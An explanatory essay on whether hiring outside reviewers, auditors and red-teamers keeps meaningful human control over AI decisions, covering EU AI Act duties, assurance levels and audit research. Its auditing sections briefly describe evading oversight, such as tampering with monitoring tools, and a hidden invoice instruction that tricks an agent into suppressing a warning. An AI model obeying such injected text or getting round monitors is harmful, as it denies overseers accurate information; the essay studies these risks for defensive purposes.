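# Does contracting out human oversight preserve meaningful control over AI decisions?

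## What is contracted out and what control requires

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system's operation or outputs to notice failures and get them corrected. Organisations that build or use AI often hire outside people or firms to do part of this work. These contractors might check a model's individual decisions, run the client's compliance function, audit a system once a year, or try to make a model fail before its developer releases it.

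People disagree about whether anyone stays in control when oversight is contracted out. Some argue that outsiders judge more freely than employees and know more about AI. Others argue that outsiders know too little about the client's cases, depend on the client for their fees, and come to produce the required records with little chance of finding or correcting a failure. An intermediate view is that an organisation can hire out the work so long as it keeps the responsibility and enough knowledge and power to act on what the contractor finds. Much of the best evidence comes from trades that outsourced audit and compliance long before AI, and it only partly applies to AI oversight.

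### Four kinds of contracted work

Live review means checking individual AI decisions before or as they take effect. The reviewer sees one case at a time on a screen that somebody else designed, which usually shows the model's output, some of the input data and perhaps a short explanation. The reviewer can change that decision if the contract allows it. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats this as the most consequential stage for oversight because a person can still step in before any harm occurs. Working conditions can also be worst at this stage. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, cites research by Ben Wagner on people who moderated social media posts after an algorithm had flagged them. They earned little and typically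 had a few seconds for each post. Wagner concluded that they were there partly to suggest human agency where very little existed.

In outsourced compliance, an outside person or firm runs a continuing function for the client, for example as its compliance officer. The contractor mostly sees what the client's staff pass on, such as complaints, incident reports and summaries of logs. It can rewrite procedures and training and press for larger changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model. An outside contractor could do the same only if the hospital had given it that power.

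An audit is a periodic outside examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria. The auditor sees documents, a sample of past decisions and, if the audited organisation permits it, the system itself. The depth of access varies considerably, and some proposals would grade audits on a scale of AI assurance levels. Most of what the auditor examines has already happened. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that reviewing logs for past errors helps only if the procedure can establish what happened. An auditor who finds a fault can report it and, where the job includes certification, withhold a certificate, but the audited organisation decides whether to fix it.

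Testers of unreleased models work earlier than any of these contractors. They try to provoke dangerous or faulty behaviour, which is called red-teaming. They see how the model responds to their own prompts, but not the office, hospital or bank that will later use it, and the version they test may not be the final one. Their findings can persuade a developer to patch or delay the model, but the testers cannot do either themselves. Manheim and Homewood classify red-teaming as oversight and reserve the word "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures. On their account, oversight that aims at prevention ultimately depends on somebody exercising control.

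People in these jobs rarely have both the power to stop a decision and a view of many cases. A live reviewer can stop a wrong decision but may see too few cases to notice that the model goes wrong for one group of people. An auditor might notice the pattern months late, and would then need someone at the client to act on it. Gaube and colleagues expect information to pass between such layers of oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report and also tells the developers that the error keeps recurring. A phone call is enough for this within one hospital, but two firms may need a contract clause that provides for it.

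### What makes control meaningful

Meaningful control is oversight that can change outcomes because the people responsible understand the system well enough to correct or stop it and have the power to do so. The phrase became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, where a soldier who approves a machine's choice of target may control very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

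Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when the facts that matter to people change. A benefits model that cuts off a claimant because a form field is blank fails this condition if no caseworker would consider that a reason to stop the benefits. The "system" includes the people and procedures around the software, so a good reviewer can supply some of the responsiveness the model lacks.

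Tracing requires that one can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Contracting can make this harder. The supplier's engineers may understand the model, the contractor's reviewer the file and the client's manager the law, without any of them understanding enough to answer for the result. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on a hiring case and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. The same risk can easily arise between a client and its contractor.

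Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examine what an individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk, which they take to be the main purpose of oversight. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

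Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides it. Sterz and colleagues use the term pseudo-options for things that do not, such as a broken stop button or the right to object in a workplace where everyone ignores objections by default. Outside advisers faced this problem in 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. As the EDPS recounts, Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, and Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

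Employees can lack causal power too. The AP describes job-centre staff in Poland whose handbook stated that the system recorded every change they made to an algorithm's data. They feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm's outcome. A contractor should therefore be compared with the in-house reviewer an organisation would really have, who may be no freer to disagree with the algorithm.

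Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it can extend to social and cultural matters as well as the software. For a contractor, it includes the operational context, meaning the local cases, people, procedures and history surrounding an AI decision. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring suffers when warning signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. This could easily happen when the reviewer has neither the logs, which the supplier holds, nor the files, which the client holds.

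Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion and boredom weaken it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, with suitable regard for everyone else involved. A reviewer with full power, full knowledge and perfect concentration may still have a reason to ignore the risk. The AP gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

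Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. This is a gap for anyone writing a contract, because "sufficient" knowledge costs money and somebody has to decide when to stop paying for it. The framework is also conceptual, and they concede that linking particular working conditions to the four requirements would in some cases take considerable empirical research.

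### Automation bias

One threat to oversight is the reviewer's own automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues describes it as using that output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Even diligent, intelligent reviewers can develop this bias, because when a system is nearly always right, their attention is more useful elsewhere. People also learn to stop checking after a long run without mishap, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

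Expertise offers limited protection against automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and novice readers. The EDPS also cites police in Durham, England, who used a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody but frequently followed the score. That alone does not prove automation bias, since officers should follow a good score. Proof would have to come from what they did when the score was wrong.

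Remedies for reviewers' over-reliance on the system have had mixed results. Reviewers can judge a case before they see the system's output, which makes them less likely to anchor on it. Training can also expose them to the system's mistakes. But reviewers can reject good outputs out of distrust, so a high override rate doesn't prove that their review is good.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Many of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits.

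The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

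The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out the deployer's obligations. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system and suspend its use when they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

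Neither article mentions contractors. An outside firm's reviewers are natural persons, like the deployer's own staff, and Article 26(3) suggests flexibility, so the most likely reading is that a deployer may contract out oversight if the reviewers have the required competence and authority. The deployer would keep the duty. The Act, as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", and a firm that only checks the outputs of a client's system does not obviously fit that definition. Financial and data-protection rules state more explicitly that responsibility stays with the body that contracts out the work.

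Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions reflected in Articles 14 and 26. The fourth, fitting intentions, is not, because the legal text covers what people do and barely addresses why they do it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the Act's heavy fines partly make up for this. But the duties rest on providers and deployers, so the fines would affect a contractor mainly through whatever its contract passes on. How a client pays its reviewers directly affects their intentions, the condition these articles cover least.

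Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that these cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance duties is to follow. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Under the draft, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision, so an organisation cannot escape the rules by hiring a contractor to take part. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has issued a non-binding guide to Article 14 that places final responsibility on people at the provider and the deployer. It recommends a "forced error" mode, which feeds reviewers wrong outputs to test whether they notice.

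The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26.

Data-protection law already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human, but EU guidelines that the AP quotes require this oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Otherwise, the decision still counts as automated. The AP's draft lists questions about how much time reviewers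 have, whether they feel able to overrule the algorithm and whether they can get information it did not have. It also states that the organisation must keep ultimate responsibility. It does not discuss contractors separately, and the insurers' intermediary is probably the closest case it covers.

### A benefits office hires a firm

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a risk model that flags 1,200 claims a week as likely overpayments. Payment on a flagged claim stops the next day unless somebody intervenes. Of these flags, 300 are wrong, though nobody at the office knows the figure. The office hires a firm to review every flag under one of the following two sets of terms.

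| | Weak contract | Strong contract |
|---|---|---|
| Time per flag | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| What the reviewer sees | The risk score and its main factors | The full claim file first, then the score; a caseworker is available by phone |
| What the reviewer can do | Recommend a correction, which the office reads at the end of the month | Cancel the flag at once; the firm can also pause a whole category of flags for two days while a named official decides |
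| Paperwork | A 15-minute form for each cancelled flag, none for a confirmed one | The same short note either way |
| Payment | A fee for each flag closed | An hourly rate |
| How the office checks the work | A count of flags closed | 20 flags known to be wrong, planted each week |

The weak contract needs 80 hours of reviewing a week, or two full-time people. The strong one needs 400 hours, or ten.

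Now take one claimant, who lives in a shelter and whose address the authorities keep secret for her safety. Her address field is blank, and the model treats the gap as a sign of fraud. (The AP uses a protected address as an example of what algorithms misread.)

A reviewer on weak terms who spots the mistake has almost no causal power, because office staff will not read the recommendation for three weeks and the claimant's money stops tomorrow. A reviewer on strong terms can cancel the flag so that the payment goes out.

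Spotting the mistake is the harder part. Under the weak contract, the reviewer sees a high score with "address missing" at the top of the list, and no indication that a blank field can be innocent. A reviewer under the strong contract has a file that may contain a note about the shelter, and can phone a caseworker if it doesn't. If the firm also tallies cancelled flags by cause, the office would know from a dozen blank addresses in one week that the model is at fault. The contract has to require that tally, since no single reviewer is likely to see all twelve.

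The pace weakens reviewers' self-control. At four minutes per flag, a reviewer handles 120 flags in an eight-hour day, and three-quarters of them are correct, so confirming soon becomes a habit. A reviewer who handles 24 a day has time to think, but can still develop the same bias toward confirming.

Under the weak contract, cancelling a flag takes the firm a quarter of an hour of paperwork, enough time to close nearly four others. The fee therefore encourages confirming flags, even if nobody at the firm tells reviewers to do so. The hourly rate removes that pressure but creates a milder one, because the firm earns more by working slowly.

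Planted errors let the office estimate how many wrong flags reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 15 of the 20 planted flags, and these are about as hard to spot as the real ones, then about 75 of the 300 wrong flags get past them each week. The office on the weak contract has only the count of closed flags. Even if it also tracked cancellations, a rate of 2% could mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewers are not paying attention. A court or regulator could well regard review under the weak contract as a token gesture.

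Most of these faults come from the terms and would remain if the office's own staff worked under them. The blank address is an exception, because an employee who had dealt with the shelter before would probably have known what it meant, even in four minutes.

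## The case for outside overseers

People who favour outside overseers argue that employees check their own organisation's work, share its interests and blind spots, and often lack the skill to test an AI system. The employee who knows about the shelter, for example, may also work for the manager who chose the model. She may hesitate to report that it keeps cutting off the wrong people, and if everyone around her trusts it, she may not look for the fault at all.

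*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed version of this argument about the companies that build the most capable AI. It argues that a developer's own safety tests have two weaknesses. First, the developer's staff cannot foresee every risk their system poses to the outside world, and close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Second, the company wants to release its product, so managers may press safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work.

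The argument about skill applies to small organisations as well. A benefits office might need a bias tester for only three weeks a year, too little to justify a post. A firm with fifteen such clients could employ the tester full-time. The tester would also see when the same fault appears at several offices, which no single office could notice. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar benefit among AI developers, because an auditor who works for several of them can compare their practices and pass on what works.

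Publishing more information would not remove the need for outside overseers. Some details of an AI system have to stay secret because competitors would copy them or criminals could use them to get around its safeguards. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can examine these details and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in the UK and the US as evidence that outsiders can find safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. But those institutes are public bodies that don't depend on fees from the companies they test, so their record is weaker evidence for hired contractors. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional stake in the growth of auditing.

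### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside experts rigorously checking a developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" AI means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

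This definition leaves out organisations that only use AI, such as the benefits office, on the grounds that fixing a fault at the developer fixes it for all of the developer's customers. Brundage and colleagues accept that somebody must still check how a system behaves where people use it.

Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust a result. The costs below are the paper's very rough estimates.

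| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to one system, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
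| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process | The company carried out no large training run in secret | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
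| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors would catch most concealment. At AAL-4, they would treat the company as a determined and well-funded cheat, much as arms inspectors treat a state.

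The higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where a correct finding about one part gives a false picture of the whole. For instance, an auditor could correctly report that a company's public chatbot has good safeguards while the company runs a riskier model internally with fewer safeguards. The report could also become out of date if the company loosened a filter the week after the audit.

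Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Until then, even a good audit with no adverse findings means only that the auditor found nothing seriously wrong in the areas it sampled, assuming the company was honest.

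The levels measure only how much an auditor can find out, and give the auditor no power to stop a release. At AAL-3, a certificate would lapse when the company made major changes, which would give the auditor some leverage if customers or insurers insisted on a valid certificate.

### Safeguards for independence

An outsider who depends on the client's goodwill can come to share the client's interests. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting, and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a developer. Auditors would also disclose their financial ties and work under standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

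Payment is more difficult. The fee should not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues admit that this is not enough, since an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. (A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested this problem.) They want the industry to move away from having companies pay their own auditors, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

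These safeguards can conflict with the need for expertise. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. With so few frontier AI developers, a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that limit. Many of the people who best understand these systems own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work on parts of an audit if they disclose their holdings, and would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. This compromise is sensible, but the best-informed members of an audit team may still be the least independent.

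Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". If the criteria are too rigid, companies will aim to meet them and neglect the safety they are meant to ensure, for example by training a model on the questions an auditor is known to ask. Formal standards also take years to change, while AI systems change within months. If the criteria are too loose, auditors can cut corners and companies can pick the auditor they like best. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed, letting the methods change, and creating a body to audit the auditors. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US. A second auditor could check an audit by repeating it with the same access.

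### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer is useful only for the faults that the first one misses. Suppose that an insider misses a fault with probability p and an outsider misses it with probability q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability pq. If the misses have a correlation r, the probability becomes:

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two reviewers' outcomes, each either "missed" or "not missed". Multiplying it by r gives the extra chance that both reviewers fail on the same case.

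If an insider and an outsider each miss 10% of faults, the benefit of using both depends on r, the correlation between their misses. Out of 300 faults, the insider alone would miss 30. Adding the outsider reduces that to 3 (1%) when r = 0, but only to about 16 (5.5%) when r = 0.5. When r = 1, the organisation pays for an outsider who finds none of the 30 faults (10%) that the insider missed.

The formula also shows how much skill an organisation could give up for a different point of view. An outsider who misses 55% of faults, independently of the insider, leaves 5.5% undetected, the same as a reviewer who misses 10% with r = 0.5. If the two reviewers know different things, r can be negative. An employee might recognise the shelter while an outside statistician notices that the model treats blank fields as fraud, and together they would miss fewer faults than two reviewers with the same individual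 error rates whose misses are unrelated.

A contractor's misses may still be related to the client's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sets out a way to grade the independence of audits of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and act with little supervision. The auditor may also rely on an AI agent. The method grades three things from 0 to 3: who controls and pays the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI system and the audited one share, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence without detection. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

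In one mathematical model, reviewers' misses are correlated only through the components they share. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice note that tricks the client's agent into suppressing a warning. An auditor's agent built on the same AI model will probably be tricked too. Adding more such agents doesn't help much, because n reviewers whose misses have pairwise correlation r are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, that is always fewer than two.

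Buying from a different vendor lowers the correlation but may leave much of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies an r of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, though, and auditors might do better or worse.

Shared management has a different role in the model, affecting whether anyone reports a fault after finding it. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm paid by the client reports 90%, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party reports all of them. If groupthink also stops insiders from noticing faults, as Brundage and colleagues argue, shared management should raise r as well, but the model leaves this effect out.

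An auditor can see only what is in the evidence. If an operator can rewrite the logs, even a skilled, independent auditor who reads the rewritten version will find nothing wrong.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault that the client's agent had missed. They consider four types of fault, including hidden instructions and altered logs. The last column gives each audit's lowest rate across the four types.

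| Who audits | Auditor's AI | Records protected from tampering? | Faults found and reported, worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family as the client's | No | 0% |
| Outside firm | Same model family as the client's | Yes | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Different models, plus fixed-rule checks | Yes | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | Different models, plus fixed-rule checks | Yes | 77.3% |
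| Regulator's appointee | Different models, plus fixed-rule checks | No | 0% |
| Regulator's appointee | Different models, plus fixed-rule checks | Yes | 85.9% |

The second and third rows count most against equating independence with being outside. An outside firm that uses the client's model family finds only 9.9% of the missed faults and reports nine-tenths of those. An internal team with different tools reports a smaller share of what it finds but finds far more. Combining different tools with an outside auditor still produces the best results.

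Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from values they chose, and have not measured any real audit. Under a less favourable assumption about the different models, the internal team's 51.6% falls to 30.6%. Those two rows still rank in the same order, but the figures are not a sound basis for setting a budget.

The model also offers little insight into people who read files themselves. They share no software with the AI system, whether or not they are on the client's payroll. Misses can still coincide because some cases are hard for everybody. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been unrelated. So a contractor who works from the client's manual and sees the same summary on the screen may repeat the client's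 mistakes, even if the two have never met.

### Research on outsourced internal audit

Accounting offers a partial test of whether outsiders do better than employees. Many companies have an internal audit function that checks their controls and records throughout the year. Some staff it with employees, some hire an outside firm, and some mix the two. A separate external auditor gives an opinion on the published accounts.

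Until 2002, American companies could hire the same firm for their internal and external audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after a series of accounting scandals, banned this. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, examined whether the practice had done harm. A firm that earned more from a client might be afraid to challenge its accounts, which accountants call economic bonding. Or the firm might learn so much about the client from the internal work that its external audit improved, which they call knowledge spillover.

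The study compared companies by their accounting risk, meaning the risk that their published accounts were misleading or fraudulent. An early version used data on 166 listed companies from 2000 to 2002 and measured risk using factors such as the likelihood of lawsuits and corrected accounts. Companies that gave internal audit work to their external auditor had lower accounting risk than companies that kept it in-house or hired another outside firm.

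The second comparison matters for AI oversight because it suggests that being an outsider is not enough. The other outside firms did not do as well, even though they were free of the conflict of interest that worried Congress. The result fits better with the idea that outsiders do well when they know the client closely. However, it is only an association. Prawitt and colleagues could not assign companies to an arrangement, and well-run companies may have been more likely to choose the combined one.

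A study from Australia and New Zealand is some evidence for keeping part of the work in-house. *Internal audit, alternative internal audit structures and the level of misappropriation* (Coram, Ferguson and Moroney, 2008) used data on stolen assets from a 2004 survey in which 491 organisations reported on fraud. The respondents were then sent a second survey about their internal audit. Organisations with an internal audit function were more likely to detect and report fraud than those without one, but those that outsourced the whole function were less likely to do so than those that did at least part of it themselves.

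This is hard to interpret because an organisation that reports little fraud may simply suffer little. Coram and colleagues read the result as a sign of better detection, which is plausible, since organisations with an internal audit function also reported more fraud than those without one. Their finding counts against contracting out everything, but not against hiring outsiders to work alongside employees, because organisations that did so were in the more successful group.

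Research on Malaysian companies complicates the case for outside overseers. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* combined a survey with company records to test whether better internal audit went with fewer abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not explain. At first, companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals. The relationship reversed once the researchers excluded companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections. Perhaps a contractor can appear good without improving the accounts, but the political connections may explain as much of the reversal as the outsourcing does.

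*The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* reports an experiment in which external auditors were more objective than internal ones. The auditors acted as consultants in the sale of a company and judged how likely it was that some of its stock had become obsolete. A high estimate would help the buyer negotiate a lower price. Internal auditors gave higher estimates when they advised the buyer than when they advised the seller, while external auditors gave similar estimates for both. This supports the claim that insiders' judgement favours the people they work for, at least when they act as advisers. The experiment didn't test whether either group would find a hidden fault.

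In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) found that internal audit was an effective check on financial reporting only when it was both independent and competent, which helps explain why the other studies disagree. An outside firm may be more independent but know less about the client, so hiring one could improve or weaken oversight, depending on whether independence or knowledge of the client was lacking.

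Accounting firms also had advantages in developing competence that AI contractors lack. They worked to established accounting rules, and much of what they learned at one client applied at the next. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against, so two competent AI auditors could examine the same company and disagree about what counts as a fault.

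## The case that contracting out weakens control

Critics argue that contracting out oversight turns checking into a formality, puts blame on people who had no power to prevent failures, and leaves the client without the knowledge it needs to judge the contractor's work. An organisation could have any one of these problems without the others.

All three problems can also arise when employees do the checking, and most of the research behind these arguments is not about contractors. Each argument therefore also depends on the premise that contracting makes the problem worse, and the evidence for that premise is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the argument.

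### Checking that becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave this argument its best-known form. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to a summary by LSE, Power's university, supervision through regulators and organisations' own internal controls was replacing direct government. Organisations adopted numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable".

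A measure that is easy to audit may have little to do with the purpose of the work. At the benefits office, an auditor can't easily tell whether claimants received the right money, but can check that every flag has a reviewer's name and a reason code. Managers who want a good audit will make sure that staff fill in those fields. Staff will then spend time on reason codes that they might have spent finding out why blank addresses raise the score. The model will continue to stop the same payments even though the next audit looks better.

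Critics of *The Audit Society* asked how auditing practices persist when so many people complain about them. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers with a model of the audit trail. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* argues that keeping an audit trail gradually shapes the attitudes of the people who keep it.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in American employment law. Civil rights statutes ban discrimination but do not make clear how employers must comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures such as anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, some of which had no real authority. As these structures spread, lawyers and judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates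 influence what it means.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) showed that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then examined who won the cases, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions. It counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a structure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. In one case, a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court said that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

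Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, with other factors held constant. Each structure that the judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%, so an unexamined policy protected employers almost as well. Krieger and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule out that judges sometimes decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. But the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more, so citing the policy was probably not just an excuse.

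In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy law, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products. Waldman argued that toothless training, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection.

All of this can happen without a contractor, and the structures in the employment cases belonged to the employers themselves. But a contract has to describe in advance what the client will pay for. A firm can easily promise to deliver 1,200 reviewed flags with a reason code for each, but it is much harder to write a clause that obliges the firm to notice whatever is wrong. The client then pays for the record of the review, and both sides have a reason to be satisfied with that record, especially when work such as claims review is rushed. Employees fill in forms too, but their managers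 are more likely to hear about the work in other ways.

A company that buys compliance software may also adopt the vendor's interpretation of the law without knowing that there was a choice, as Waldman describes in *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*. The software is built on that interpretation, and almost nobody outside the vendor can see how its designers arrived at it. Waldman grants that outside experts can do work that many companies, especially start-ups, can't do themselves.

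Defenders of contracting can reply that some visible structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research on agreements that set employers goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities. The agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, whereas diversity training did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's book, also argues that managers' versions of the law do not always harm equality. The successful agreements had concrete goals, and somebody would hold the employer accountable for meeting them. A contract can have these features too, perhaps more easily than a job description can. The benefits office could require the firm to catch a certain share of planted errors, and replace the firm if it failed. On this view, oversight becomes a ritual because the office pays for records, and it could pay for caught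 errors instead.

Researchers could test this fairly by planting the same errors in contracted and in-house reviews and counting how many led to corrections. If contractors working under ordinary terms did as well as employees, there would be little reason to think contracting makes ritual more likely. Power's broader claim would be weaker if organisations with fuller audit trails also had fewer undetected failures.

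### Blame without power

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do,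 the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback the system gave them. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

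Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish says this was likely because the operators had no way of seeing the malfunction and because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry. An operator is more likely to be blamed if the accident becomes public at once and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it. A contracted reviewer could easily be in that position, because the reviewer's name is on the confirmed flag and a newspaper could print the claimant's story before anybody has examined the model.

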